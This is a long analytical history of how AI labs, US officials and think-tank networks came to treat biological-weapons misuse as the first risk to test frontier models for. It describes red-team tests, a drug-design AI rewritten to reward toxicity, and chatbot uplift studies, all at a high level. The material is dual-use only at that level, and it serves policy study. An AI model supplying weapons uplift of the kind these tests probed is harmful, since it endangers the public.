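In 2023 Anthropic justified its focus on biological misuse by the danger itself and by the work's usefulness for addressing later risks. Amodei told senators that the danger was severe and near. He also said that long-term risks were abstract and hard to address through policy, so it might be best to approach them indirectly, through nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". He described testing as scaffolding that could start with one risk and later cover many. Anthropic also expected its method to be useful later for risks such as deception by a model.

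The company also wrote that governments were "naturally familiar with" national security and could therefore work with labs on it. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* records that a former British government official led the wider programme of such tests. This suggests that the company had someone who understood how officials thought about threats, though it doesn't show that any government directed the work.

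These remarks could mean that governments led indirectly. Officials had treated biological weapons as a serious threat for decades, so a company that wanted their attention had an obvious reason to choose that danger. Anthropic may therefore have been adapting its message to an existing government priority, even if no official asked it to. The sceptics' commercial explanation could also be true, because testing rules designed around Anthropic's methods might have suited its business.

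Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because governments were at least as familiar with nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Tests in either area would also have given Anthropic practice for more distant risks. Familiarity and practice explain why a company might start with national security, but Anthropic's judgement about the danger better explains why it started with biology. In 2025, Anthropic cited the reach of a virus and the easier supply of materials. Amodei added in his 2026 essay that cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people and might be easier to defend against.

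He wrote that comparison three years after the study began, so it may not describe exactly how the company reasoned in January 2023. But it fits his Senate testimony that July, when he singled out biology from a list that also included cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry. Most likely, Anthropic chose biology because it judged the danger to be exceptional, and found the issue easier to promote because officials already understood biological weapons. That would still count as leadership, since governments had long known about the threat, but that knowledge alone had not led them to test chatbots for it.

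## The case for governments: official warnings before the labs went public

In 2020, before Anthropic existed and about two years before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a Swiss government laboratory asked a small American drug company to consider how people might misuse its AI. The company tried misusing it, and by March 2022 its scientists were in touch with the White House about the results. In October 2022 a member of Congress urged the president's advisers to address AI's risks to biosecurity. In early 2023 Matheny, who had recently worked in the White House, began warning congressional committees. All of this came before OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in mid-March 2023.

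### A Swiss invitation to a drug company

Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss defence ministry, is the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a three-day meeting where scientists and disarmament experts discuss how new chemistry and biology might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, to give a talk on how someone could misuse that kind of AI.

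The talk led to a paper in March 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues. Two of its four authors worked for the company, one at King's College London and one at Spiez Laboratory. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, later described what followed in a slide presentation of the same name. Ekins and his co-authors wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us," even during the company's projects on Ebola and on toxins that attack the nervous system.

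To prepare the talk, Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina used the company's drug-design software. The software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally rewarding a predicted medical effect and penalising predicted toxicity. Ekins and Urbina changed the scoring to reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

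The researchers chose not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who later expressed doubts about chatbots to Semafor, told Scientific American that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice", and that regulation could be premature without evidence that the software made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons work.

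Whatever the size of the danger, this is the clearest known case of a government body causing a company to test its own AI for misuse. The company had little reason to invent this account, since it makes its scientists look naive, their own word. Spiez, the Swiss laboratory, also reviewed and approved the paper before submission. But Spiez supplied only the question, and the company devised the test. The company had just over a dozen employees and did not train general-purpose models, so its experience doesn't show that any government had the same effect on a frontier lab.

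A frontier lab also had some influence in the other direction. When Ekins and his co-authors later listed ways to prevent such misuse, they included a waiting list for access to a model, citing GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had initially restricted in this way.

### From the paper to the White House

Ekins's presentation lists people who took a professional interest in the work. The first entry, for March 2022, is the White House science office and the National Security Council. In June Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. In August he was invited to speak to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and gave a talk to a national laboratory. The list also includes a phone call with the FBI. WRAL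 TechWire, a local business news site, reported that he had also met the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department.

The White House heard about the experiment roughly five months before OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 and roughly ten months before Anthropic began its biology study. This is good evidence that American officials were interested early. It doesn't show that they knew something the labs did not. The paper was public, the Economist, the Financial Times, the Washington Post and the BBC all covered the work, and anyone at OpenAI could have read about it in the same month the White House heard.

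The labs and the government differed more in what they did next. OpenAI began testing a model that summer. The known official response was meetings, talks and invitations, and Ekins doesn't link any of them to a change in policy. His co-author Filippa Lentzos told Scientific American that the work "could form a useful springboard for policy development". The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the paper in a letter to the White House science office more than four years after it came out.

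### Representative Eshoo's letter

On 18 October 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office, asking them to address the risks AI posed to biosecurity. She announced the letter a week later, more than four months before Matheny's first testimony of 2023 and almost five months before the system card.

DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP* summarises Eshoo's argument. In an earlier letter to the science office about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, she had argued that AI models released without safeguards could cause harm. She now argued that the problem was especially acute in biosecurity, because people could easily turn drug-design models into tools for designing lethal molecules. She wanted the government to be as vigilant about such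 software as it would be "with physical resources such as molecules or biologics".

Her example closely matches the experiment that Ekins and Urbina had published seven months earlier. If she took it from them, a Swiss invitation had led, through a company and a journal, to a demand on the White House. The influence would then have run between governments and outside experts, without involving a frontier lab.

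The letter is also weaker evidence for the executive branch than for Congress. Eshoo asked the White House to address a danger, which suggests she thought it was not yet doing enough, even though its staff had been in contact with Ekins in March. In 2023, she and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI and biosecurity.

### Matheny's three appearances before Congress

Matheny testified to three congressional committees within seven weeks in early 2023. In his spoken remarks, he connected AI with biological weapons more closely each time.

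On 28 February, Jason Matheny told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were both dangerous, but he described a different threat from each. In *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he warned that advances in synthetic biology might let governments, groups or even one person build new viruses that could kill millions. For AI, he warned of cyber weapons and disinformation. His six requests were all about intelligence work. They included asking the agencies to give both technologies higher priority, gather more information on foreign companies and governments, and obtain security clearances for hundreds of private-sector experts. He also asked for formal assessments that would include the risk of deliberate or accidental misuse.

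Eight days later, on 8 March, Matheny spoke to the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. He reused much of the earlier statement, including its warning of "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared", but this time the dangers he attributed to AI included "the design of advanced biological weapons". The last of his eight requests was for more spending on biosecurity and biodefence. He also asked Congress to consider regulating AI, but did not tie that request to biology.

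The simplest explanation for the change is that the second hearing was about AI alone, so he had to discuss biology as part of that subject. He may also have received the draft GPT-4 system card he commented on between the two hearings. Either way, in his February statement to the intelligence committee, a week before his best-known warning, he discussed AI and engineered viruses without saying that AI could help produce them. This counts against the idea that he was simply passing on a settled official view of AI as a route to biological weapons.

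The record of the March hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also shows that the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, raised the subject. After Matheny said that AI could be used to develop new pathogens, Peters asked how worried people should be about AI systems "being weaponized perhaps, to find biotoxins or chemical warfare agents". Matheny's prepared statement did not mention toxins or chemical weapons, so Peters or his staff probably got the idea elsewhere. The toxic-molecule experiment is an obvious possible source, but committee staff had also interviewed the witnesses beforehand and could have heard the idea from them.

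In his answers, Matheny focused on states, especially China. He cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an early example of AI speeding up biology. He said such progress could help medicine, but could also help a government with fewer scruples develop pathogens. He was particularly concerned about weapons aimed at specific populations.

Biology was a minor part of the hearing. Peters did not mention it in his opening remarks, which covered bias, false information, competition with China and jobs. The other senators' questions covered subjects such as children's safety online, cyberattacks, elections, deepfakes and the shortage of skilled workers. Republicans boycotted the hearing because of a dispute over a witness. Matheny's warning is therefore good evidence of when someone told Congress about the danger, but it is not evidence that Congress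 then treated it as a priority.

### Large models and the call for a licence

By the time Matheny spoke to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and described testing the model for weapons risks. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), does not mention biology. It is mostly about keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands through export controls on chips, checks on the customers of cloud-computing firms and AI developers, and better protection against theft.

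He also wanted the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security, to make companies report their largest projects. His examples were computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These thresholds measure a project's size, not a model's capabilities in biology.

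During questioning, he told the subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, that people could use "some of these large models" to develop "very capable biological weapons", according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He called for "a licensing regime" for powerful models, with guarantees of security before they were deployed. When another senator asked what kept him up at night, he named new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He thought the most likely danger came from models that adversaries had stolen from American companies or built with American technology.

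Of Matheny's three appearances, this one is the best evidence that governments led in proposing what to do. He asked for binding rules on the companies three months before Amodei asked the Senate to require safety tests. But he spoke a month after OpenAI published its findings on GPT-4, and he connected biological weapons with large models, the kind the labs were testing, only after a lab had publicly done so.

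Manchin replied that his biggest fear was fabricated speech and images, including a fake declaration of war. He asked the witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. He was willing to consider rules for AI, but biological weapons were not his main reason.

This testimony may not count as a government warning. Matheny spoke as the head of RAND, and he wrote in his statements for the two Senate hearings that the opinions were his alone. But he had worked for both the National Security Council and the White House science office, the two bodies at the top of Ekins's list of contacts. If he formed his view there, the testimony is delayed evidence of concern inside the government, but if he formed it among researchers outside, the testimony supports the case for outside experts.

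### Official work before 2022

The government's interest in biosecurity is much older than these warnings, and some of its earlier work involved AI. In September 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked for proposals for a programme to assess whether pieces of DNA were dangerous. The programme ran from June 2017 to September 2022, according to IARPA's *Fun GCAT*. Matheny is a former director of IARPA.

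Existing screening methods compared DNA with a list of known threats. They worked poorly on short or heavily altered sequences and often needed an expert to check the result. IARPA's researchers trained software to determine what organism each sequence came from, what it did and how dangerous it was. The tools could screen sequences of fewer than 50 DNA letters. Several national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and an army institute for infectious diseases helped test them.

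By 2017, years before OpenAI tested GPT-4, part of the US government was paying for research that applied AI to biosecurity. The research used AI for defence, with software that was meant to detect harmful organisms somebody had created by accident or on purpose. IARPA (2018) described the programme to the public that way. The programme is evidence that officials had relevant expertise, and it bears on the later history of synthesis screening, but it was not a warning that AI might help an attacker.

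A 2018 study for the Defense Department supports the same conclusion. Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) reported that the committee behind the study wanted the government to monitor engineered organisms as closely as it had followed physics and chemistry during the Cold War. According to CIDRAP's *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats*, the committee ranked new biological techniques by how much concern they deserved, and the top three were recreating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous and using microbes to produce harmful substances inside the body. Biotechnology poses all three dangers whether or not an attacker has help from AI.

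The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and on which Matheny served, came to the subject through AI. In its 2021 final report, the summary of the first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, opens by warning that the government "is not prepared to defend the United States" in an age of AI. The commission argued that AI was transforming existing threats and creating new ones. Its concerns ranged widely, starting with the country's growing exposure to cyberattacks.

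In October 2022, the month of Eshoo's letter, the White House published a new National Biodefense Strategy. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, cites the strategy for the view that biosecurity is critical to American security and the economy. The strategy was a commitment to biosecurity in general, covering natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. It helps to explain why officials were receptive when the labs and outside experts came to them about AI, but it does not show that the White House had already made AI a biosecurity priority.

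### A different tool and a different attacker

OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether a chatbot could help individuals and small groups who lacked scientific training, but most of these early warnings were about other risks. Ekins and Eshoo warned about software that designs molecules, which would mostly help people who already had the skills to make them. Matheny warned in March that states might use AI to develop worse pathogens.

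At the March hearing, Matheny told Senator Maggie Hassan that language models could write software, and that this might let many more people carry out cyberattacks that only states could then manage, because the attacks would take less technical skill. The biological version of this argument, which he did not make at the hearing, was the core of what OpenAI published a week later and Anthropic in July.

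Who set the priority depends on which danger is meant. People in and around government have a good claim to have raised the general danger that AI might make biological weapons worse before the labs did. But the labs have a better claim than they do to the more specific concern that chatbots might put such weapons within reach of amateurs, because the labs had begun testing for it before any of these officials described it in public. The July 2023 commitments called for red teaming of general-purpose models, which is closer to what the labs had been doing.

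The warnings also put no obligation on the labs. Spiez asked for a talk, Eshoo asked the White House to act, and Matheny asked Congress and the agencies for spending, intelligence and regulation. None of them had the power alone to make a company test a model. Neither Eshoo's letter nor Matheny's testimony can explain why the labs began, because OpenAI had been recruiting testers for about two months when Eshoo wrote, and Anthropic's study had started before Matheny testified.

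The toxic-molecule paper is the only public event in the governments' case that came early enough to influence OpenAI's decision. It appeared five months before the recruiting began, and chemistry was one of the main fields from which OpenAI sought testers. Andrew White's chemical-weapons test of GPT-4 also resembles what Ekins and Urbina did. But OpenAI does not cite the paper in its section on weapons, and a company testing for dangerous chemistry would not have needed the paper to think of such an exercise. If the paper did influence OpenAI, Spiez deserves some credit for prompting it, but the American and British governments do not.

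### What secrecy could hide

The public record probably understates what governments did. Ekins's contacts with the FBI and the CIA became public because he and a local news site mentioned them. At least half a dozen parts of the US government took an interest in a single experiment by his very small company. It would be surprising if none of them had also been curious about OpenAI, which was about to release a far more capable system. An official could have suggested in the first half of 2022 that OpenAI test its system for weapons risks, without leaving a public trace.

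Some of the government's analysis is also secret. At the April hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that the AI commission had produced a classified report alongside the public one, and complained that even the chairmen of other committees often could not read it. Rounds was interested in its use for health care and other civilian purposes, and did not say that it discussed biological weapons. It could still contain an early warning that neither the labs nor most of Congress saw. Such a warning would show that the government had the concern first, but it could hardly have influenced the companies.

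Secret government work could therefore change the answer, but how much depends on what the work was. A classified study from 2021 would strengthen the government's claim to have raised the concern. A secret test of a language model before August 2022 would mean that the government had acted first. Showing that the government caused the labs to act would require evidence of contact with them, such as a dated request to OpenAI from before the company chose the fields for its tests.

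Matheny's testimony gives some reason to doubt that the government was far ahead in secret. He told all three committees that judging these technologies required expertise "concentrated in the private sector" that had rarely been used for national security. He recommended bringing company experts into government on short-term appointments, with clearances. He could not have revealed a classified programme, and he may not have known of every one. But he had recently worked on technology and national security in the White House, and he described a government that needed AI companies' help to understand their technology.

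## The case for outside experts and funders who advised both sides

People who credit outside experts and funders think labs and officials came to the same opinion because they listened to the same few people, who moved between government and research institutes and often had the same donor. Their clearest example is Jason Matheny. Within about a year, he commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, testified to several congressional committees, headed an organisation that helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, and joined a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Journalists have documented these links well, but most of the reporting is about AI policy in general, so it is much less clear how the links affected biosecurity.

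### From intelligence research to Anthropic's trust

According to *Jason Matheny*, a short biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Matheny directed the intelligence research agency IARPA and was the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He then led White House policy on technology and national security, with posts at the National Security Council and the science office, and became head of RAND in July 2022.

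Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). So he was there in March 2022, when the same two bodies took an interest in the toxic-molecule experiment. Ekins did not name the officials he dealt with, and Matheny may have had nothing to do with it. But some of the best evidence of early government concern comes from offices where Matheny, a recent think-tank director, held a senior post.

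The Examiner used freedom of information law to obtain documents about one of Matheny's appointments. While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

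Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe, secure and trustworthy. He called it an honour to take leave from his professorship to do this in the White House. He said he had scrupulously followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper also sought comment from Matheny through RAND but printed none.

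These documents show that Matheny brought a former colleague into government. They contain little about biology, and the Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, told senators in September 2023 that he had managed research at IARPA on subjects including AI and biosecurity, and had then worked for the science office and the National Security Council (Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Both he and Matheny had dealt with biosecurity as officials before they joined RAND. Matheny was IARPA's director in 2016, when the agency began its programme on detecting dangerous DNA. It is therefore misleading to treat RAND's experts as outsiders who introduced the government to the subject.

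Matheny's link with Anthropic began in September 2023, when he became one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can select and remove some of the company's directors. By then Anthropic had published an outline of its biology study and Amodei had testified, so the seat can't explain why the company chose biology. His term did overlap with the last weeks of work on Biden's order. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that it would end on 31 December 2023.

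### Open Philanthropy's grants

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article of 13 October, traced much of this network to one donor. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that has paid particular attention to threats to human survival. The article gives these grants:

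| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | AI safety |
| Before its 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Funding the think tank |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Funding the think tank |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowships | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |

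CSET depended on the foundation for almost all its money, and Matheny had discretion over how RAND spent its two grants. Only the $10 million grant to RAND was specifically for biosecurity. That grant came after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun their tests and after Matheny's warnings to senators in March and April, so it can't have caused either. It could have increased RAND's influence in the second half of the year. The foundation had also supported biosecurity researchers at several think tanks, and some of that money may have arrived earlier.

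The foundation's ties to the labs were personal as well as financial. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with Dario Amodei. He also sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

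The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, in Bordelon's words, placed people directly in government. It paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing at which Amodei testified, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

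These placements are limited evidence. Young's office said that its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with the senator's work on a biotechnology commission. Blumenthal's office said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry, but it would not say whether his fellow was helping with a plan to license AI developers. Bordelon did not establish that the fellow was already in Blumenthal's office in July.

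Critics of the network mostly worried about its influence on policy, not about biology. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, and that licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows drafting laws on subjects their funders had an interest in.

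### How the funder and its grantees replied

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly. Even then, he said, the foundation had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. It also supported many AI policy researchers who did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Levine called it "misguided" to think that financial gain motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. The grant to OpenAI had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine also disputed that regulation would favour the big labs, saying that rules aimed at the most powerful models would cost those companies more and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz said his investment in Anthropic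 had the same purpose as his philanthropy, and promised to put any returns into that work.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risks, or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Its fellows held varied views on whether AI threatened human existence. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. He and Levine noted that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

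An earlier Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship, from August 2022, is in some tension with part of this answer. It said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's analysis or results, and that the 2023 grants had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. RAND had reviewed whether Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust created a conflict of interest, and Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Hiday also said analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

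On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of another philanthropic network, saying that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed this and said that the plan was not yet final. On the same day, Matheny told a Senate subcommittee that powerful models needed a licensing regime. RAND's leaders were evidently promoting the same policy in public and in private, but it was a policy for AI in general, not for biology in particular.

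The replies deal mainly with motives and conclusions, but a funder can influence which subjects people study without changing either. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said he understood that the foundation's grants often came with few conditions beyond a request to focus on a certain area. He argued that with enough of this money, think tanks all start to repeat the same concern, and people who doubt it become reluctant to say so on the record. He added that even critics thought most of those involved were sincere. Money could plausibly set a priority this way without anyone giving an order. But Bordelon was talking about existential risk from AI, and he gave no example of a grant that turned a researcher towards biology.

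### RAND's part in the executive order

Politico published a second article by Bordelon in mid-December, this time about Biden's order. Its evidence came from an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to the news-summary site Best of AI. Some RAND staff complained at the meeting about the organisation's links to effective altruism.

In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the article's main findings in a hostile letter to Matheny. He wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4 of the order. Matheny himself had said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

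The role described there is larger than it sounds, and the researcher who spoke to Politico objected to exactly that role. Liberty Nation, an opinion site, quotes the researcher as saying that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have helped officials carry out their own priorities. If RAND was the first to suggest a provision, it led in the sense of deciding what the policy would contain, whoever wrote the final wording.

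RAND saw nothing improper in this. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday told Politico RAND exists to study important subjects and share its findings. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with his earlier remark if Alstott and other colleagues did the work.

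Politico's reporting on RAND's role was most specific about the rules requiring developers of powerful models to report to the government. It is less clear whether RAND also worked on the biological provisions. Section 4 contains both the reporting rules and the provisions on biological weapons and synthesis screening, so RAND could have worked heavily on that section without contributing to the biological provisions.

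The best reason to think that RAND's influence extended to biology is Alstott's testimony of 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing. Two of his six recommendations were about synthetic DNA. He wanted companies that sell it, or the machines that make it, to check who their customers are. He also wanted any genetic material above a certain length to be screened for danger, and suggested 50 base pairs (the units of DNA). IARPA's programme had produced tools that worked on sequences about that short. The other four recommendations covered reports on large computing clusters, protection against the theft of models, independent safety assessments, and a way for companies and government to share safety problems without penalty.

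Cruz overstated the match when he claimed that the order took up all six. Alstott wanted a power to hold back models that failed an assessment, and the order gave nobody that power. Even a close match would be weak evidence that the testimony influenced the order. RAND may already have been working with the White House by September, so both could reflect the same discussions. Biosecurity specialists had also been calling for better DNA screening for years.

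Sella Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, which worked on synthesis screening and on AI in biology, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. He told VentureBeat that the centre's staff had not been directly involved in the order and had not known about it. He said their work had not affected the order's security rules but "may have indirectly influenced other non-security parts". He also complained that Politico had written about ordinary policy research in a conspiratorial tone.

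Nevo could speak only for his own centre, and Alstott worked elsewhere in RAND. So RAND probably helped write the reporting rules. It certainly recommended biological measures like those later included in the order, but nobody has shown that it drafted them. The two also overlapped, because the reporting rules covered companies' results from tests related to biological weapons. If RAND drafted that clause, it influenced policy on biology even if it did no work on the DNA provisions.

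### Casagrande's box of test tubes

Rocco Casagrande is the adviser with the clearest connection to both sides. His firm, Gryphon, tested models for Anthropic, and he then briefed White House officials on what such models could do. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, quotes at length from a Bloomberg article describing the meeting. In spring 2023, Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. They contained the ingredients for a dangerous pathogen, unassembled and not infectious. He told officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose a biological agent and obtain materials, and that AI would soon help to devise worse agents.

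Bloomberg did not give the month. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), published in The New York Times at the end of April, said the demonstration took place "nearly three years ago", which fits May or June 2023 better than March or April. It is also unclear who arranged the meeting. Anthropic let Casagrande share his findings freely with the government, so it allowed the briefing but may not have proposed it. The Times describes a White House meeting on biological risks, so officials might equally have planned it and invited him.

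The accounts differ on which chatbot was involved. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen and gave advice on buying the materials, and that Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, to buy the DNA. According to the Times, Esvelt got the instructions from ChatGPT and packed the box, which a colleague then took to the White House. The MIT Media Lab also names ChatGPT. Both versions could be true if each man consulted a different model about the same virus.

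If the instructions came from ChatGPT, the box revealed nothing about Anthropic's study. But since Anthropic had let Casagrande present his findings, officials probably heard about the study too. The briefing is therefore the best-documented occasion on which a lab's own test results could have reached the White House before the July commitments. The Times calls the demonstration stunning, but doesn't say what officials did next.

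The blogger Chemjobber compared the box to a raw steak, thought it had fooled people without scientific training, and argued that university libraries would probably serve an attacker better than a chatbot. The criticism is fair about uplift, because the tubes showed that someone could buy the ingredients, which is mostly a weakness in DNA sales, but not that they needed a chatbot to do it. An official could have left the meeting more worried about AI, DNA suppliers, or both, and the order later dealt with both.

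The labs and the outside experts can each claim some credit for the briefing. Anthropic had approached Gryphon, paid for the tests and given permission to discuss them. The experts decided how to present the danger to officials, and the object in a box that they chose was much more memorable than a table of test scores would have been.

### Two experiments outside the labs

Esvelt was also one of the scientists behind the MIT classroom exercise, which appeared in June 2023. Science Business reported that three groups of students took part. The chatbots proposed pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The practical lesson was the same as that of the box of test tubes. The exercise came too late to have prompted either lab's tests, but early enough to have affected the July pledges and the order.

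Esvelt contributed to both demonstrations, so they were not really independent. An official who heard from Casagrande in the spring and read about the MIT students in June might have thought two groups had separately reached the same conclusion. Esvelt has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, though the Times does not say when.

RAND, working with Gryphon, ran a more serious test of whether chatbots made a difference. Teams of similar experience and training planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. The EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that there were 12 teams and that each spent 80 hours on the task.

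In an early summary for a Senate forum in December 2023, Casagrande reported a significant benefit for operational planning but not for the science. The results RAND published in 2024 were less alarming, with no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Semafor had noted in November 2023 that the final results were still to come, so anyone at the White House who knew about the experiment before Biden signed the order had, at most, preliminary findings.

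Both results could be correct. Casagrande had separated operations from science, and a gain in one might not show up in a judgement of the whole plan. The experiment also had only 12 teams, divided equally, so a standard statistical test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the average team with a model did better than roughly 96% of teams without one. The published result is good evidence against a huge advantage, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

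Casagrande offered two explanations for the weak scientific results. The models may have made too many errors to support a long scientific project, in which case the danger would grow as models improved. Or the participants, many of whom were new to chatbots, may not have known how to use them well, and the experiment would then have underestimated what the models of 2023 could already do.

Alstott was less cautious. In September, months before RAND published its result, he told senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" with attacks that would cause pandemics. That may have been true, since "assisting" could mean very little. But RAND's experiment did not show that the models' assistance was better than what people could find on the internet, so Alstott had given officials a firmer warning than the measurements supported.

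### Did the network choose biology?

Shared jobs and funding could mean a donor changed people's minds, or that people who already agreed had found each other. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support those who share their views. Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. If he was right, many of the links Bordelon found would exist even if nobody had influenced anybody.

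The money would still have mattered in that case, because a foundation that pays for a think tank or a dozen congressional staff increases the number of people who can put an argument to officials, even if it changes nobody's opinion. Both supporters and critics of the network told Bordelon that Washington had few technical experts of its own, so each additional one probably had a lot of influence.

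But a donor's influence over AI policy would not explain why biology came first. Bordelon described a network that was concerned above all with AI as a threat to human survival and treated biosecurity as closely related. If the network had simply passed its own priorities to the government, the loss of human control over AI should have come first. The network may have promoted biological weapons because officials would take them more seriously than a machine that escapes control. That would be a kind of influence, but it would also mean that the government's existing concerns determined which of the network's worries officials took up.

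RAND's statements suggest that the network had not settled on biology early. In February 2023 Matheny had not yet connected AI with engineered viruses, and his written statement in April did not mention biology. By September Alstott was calling biosecurity a particular concern about AI. In the months between, OpenAI published its weapons tests, Casagrande briefed the White House, and Anthropic released an outline of its study. The labs may have influenced RAND at least as much as RAND influenced them.

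Biosecurity specialists did not all agree either. The Semafor article reported that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the practical obstacles that specialists in the field described. Officials and companies in 2023 seem to have heard more from Casagrande and Esvelt than from doubters such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In the best-documented case, Anthropic chose which experts to consult, and it went to Gryphon.

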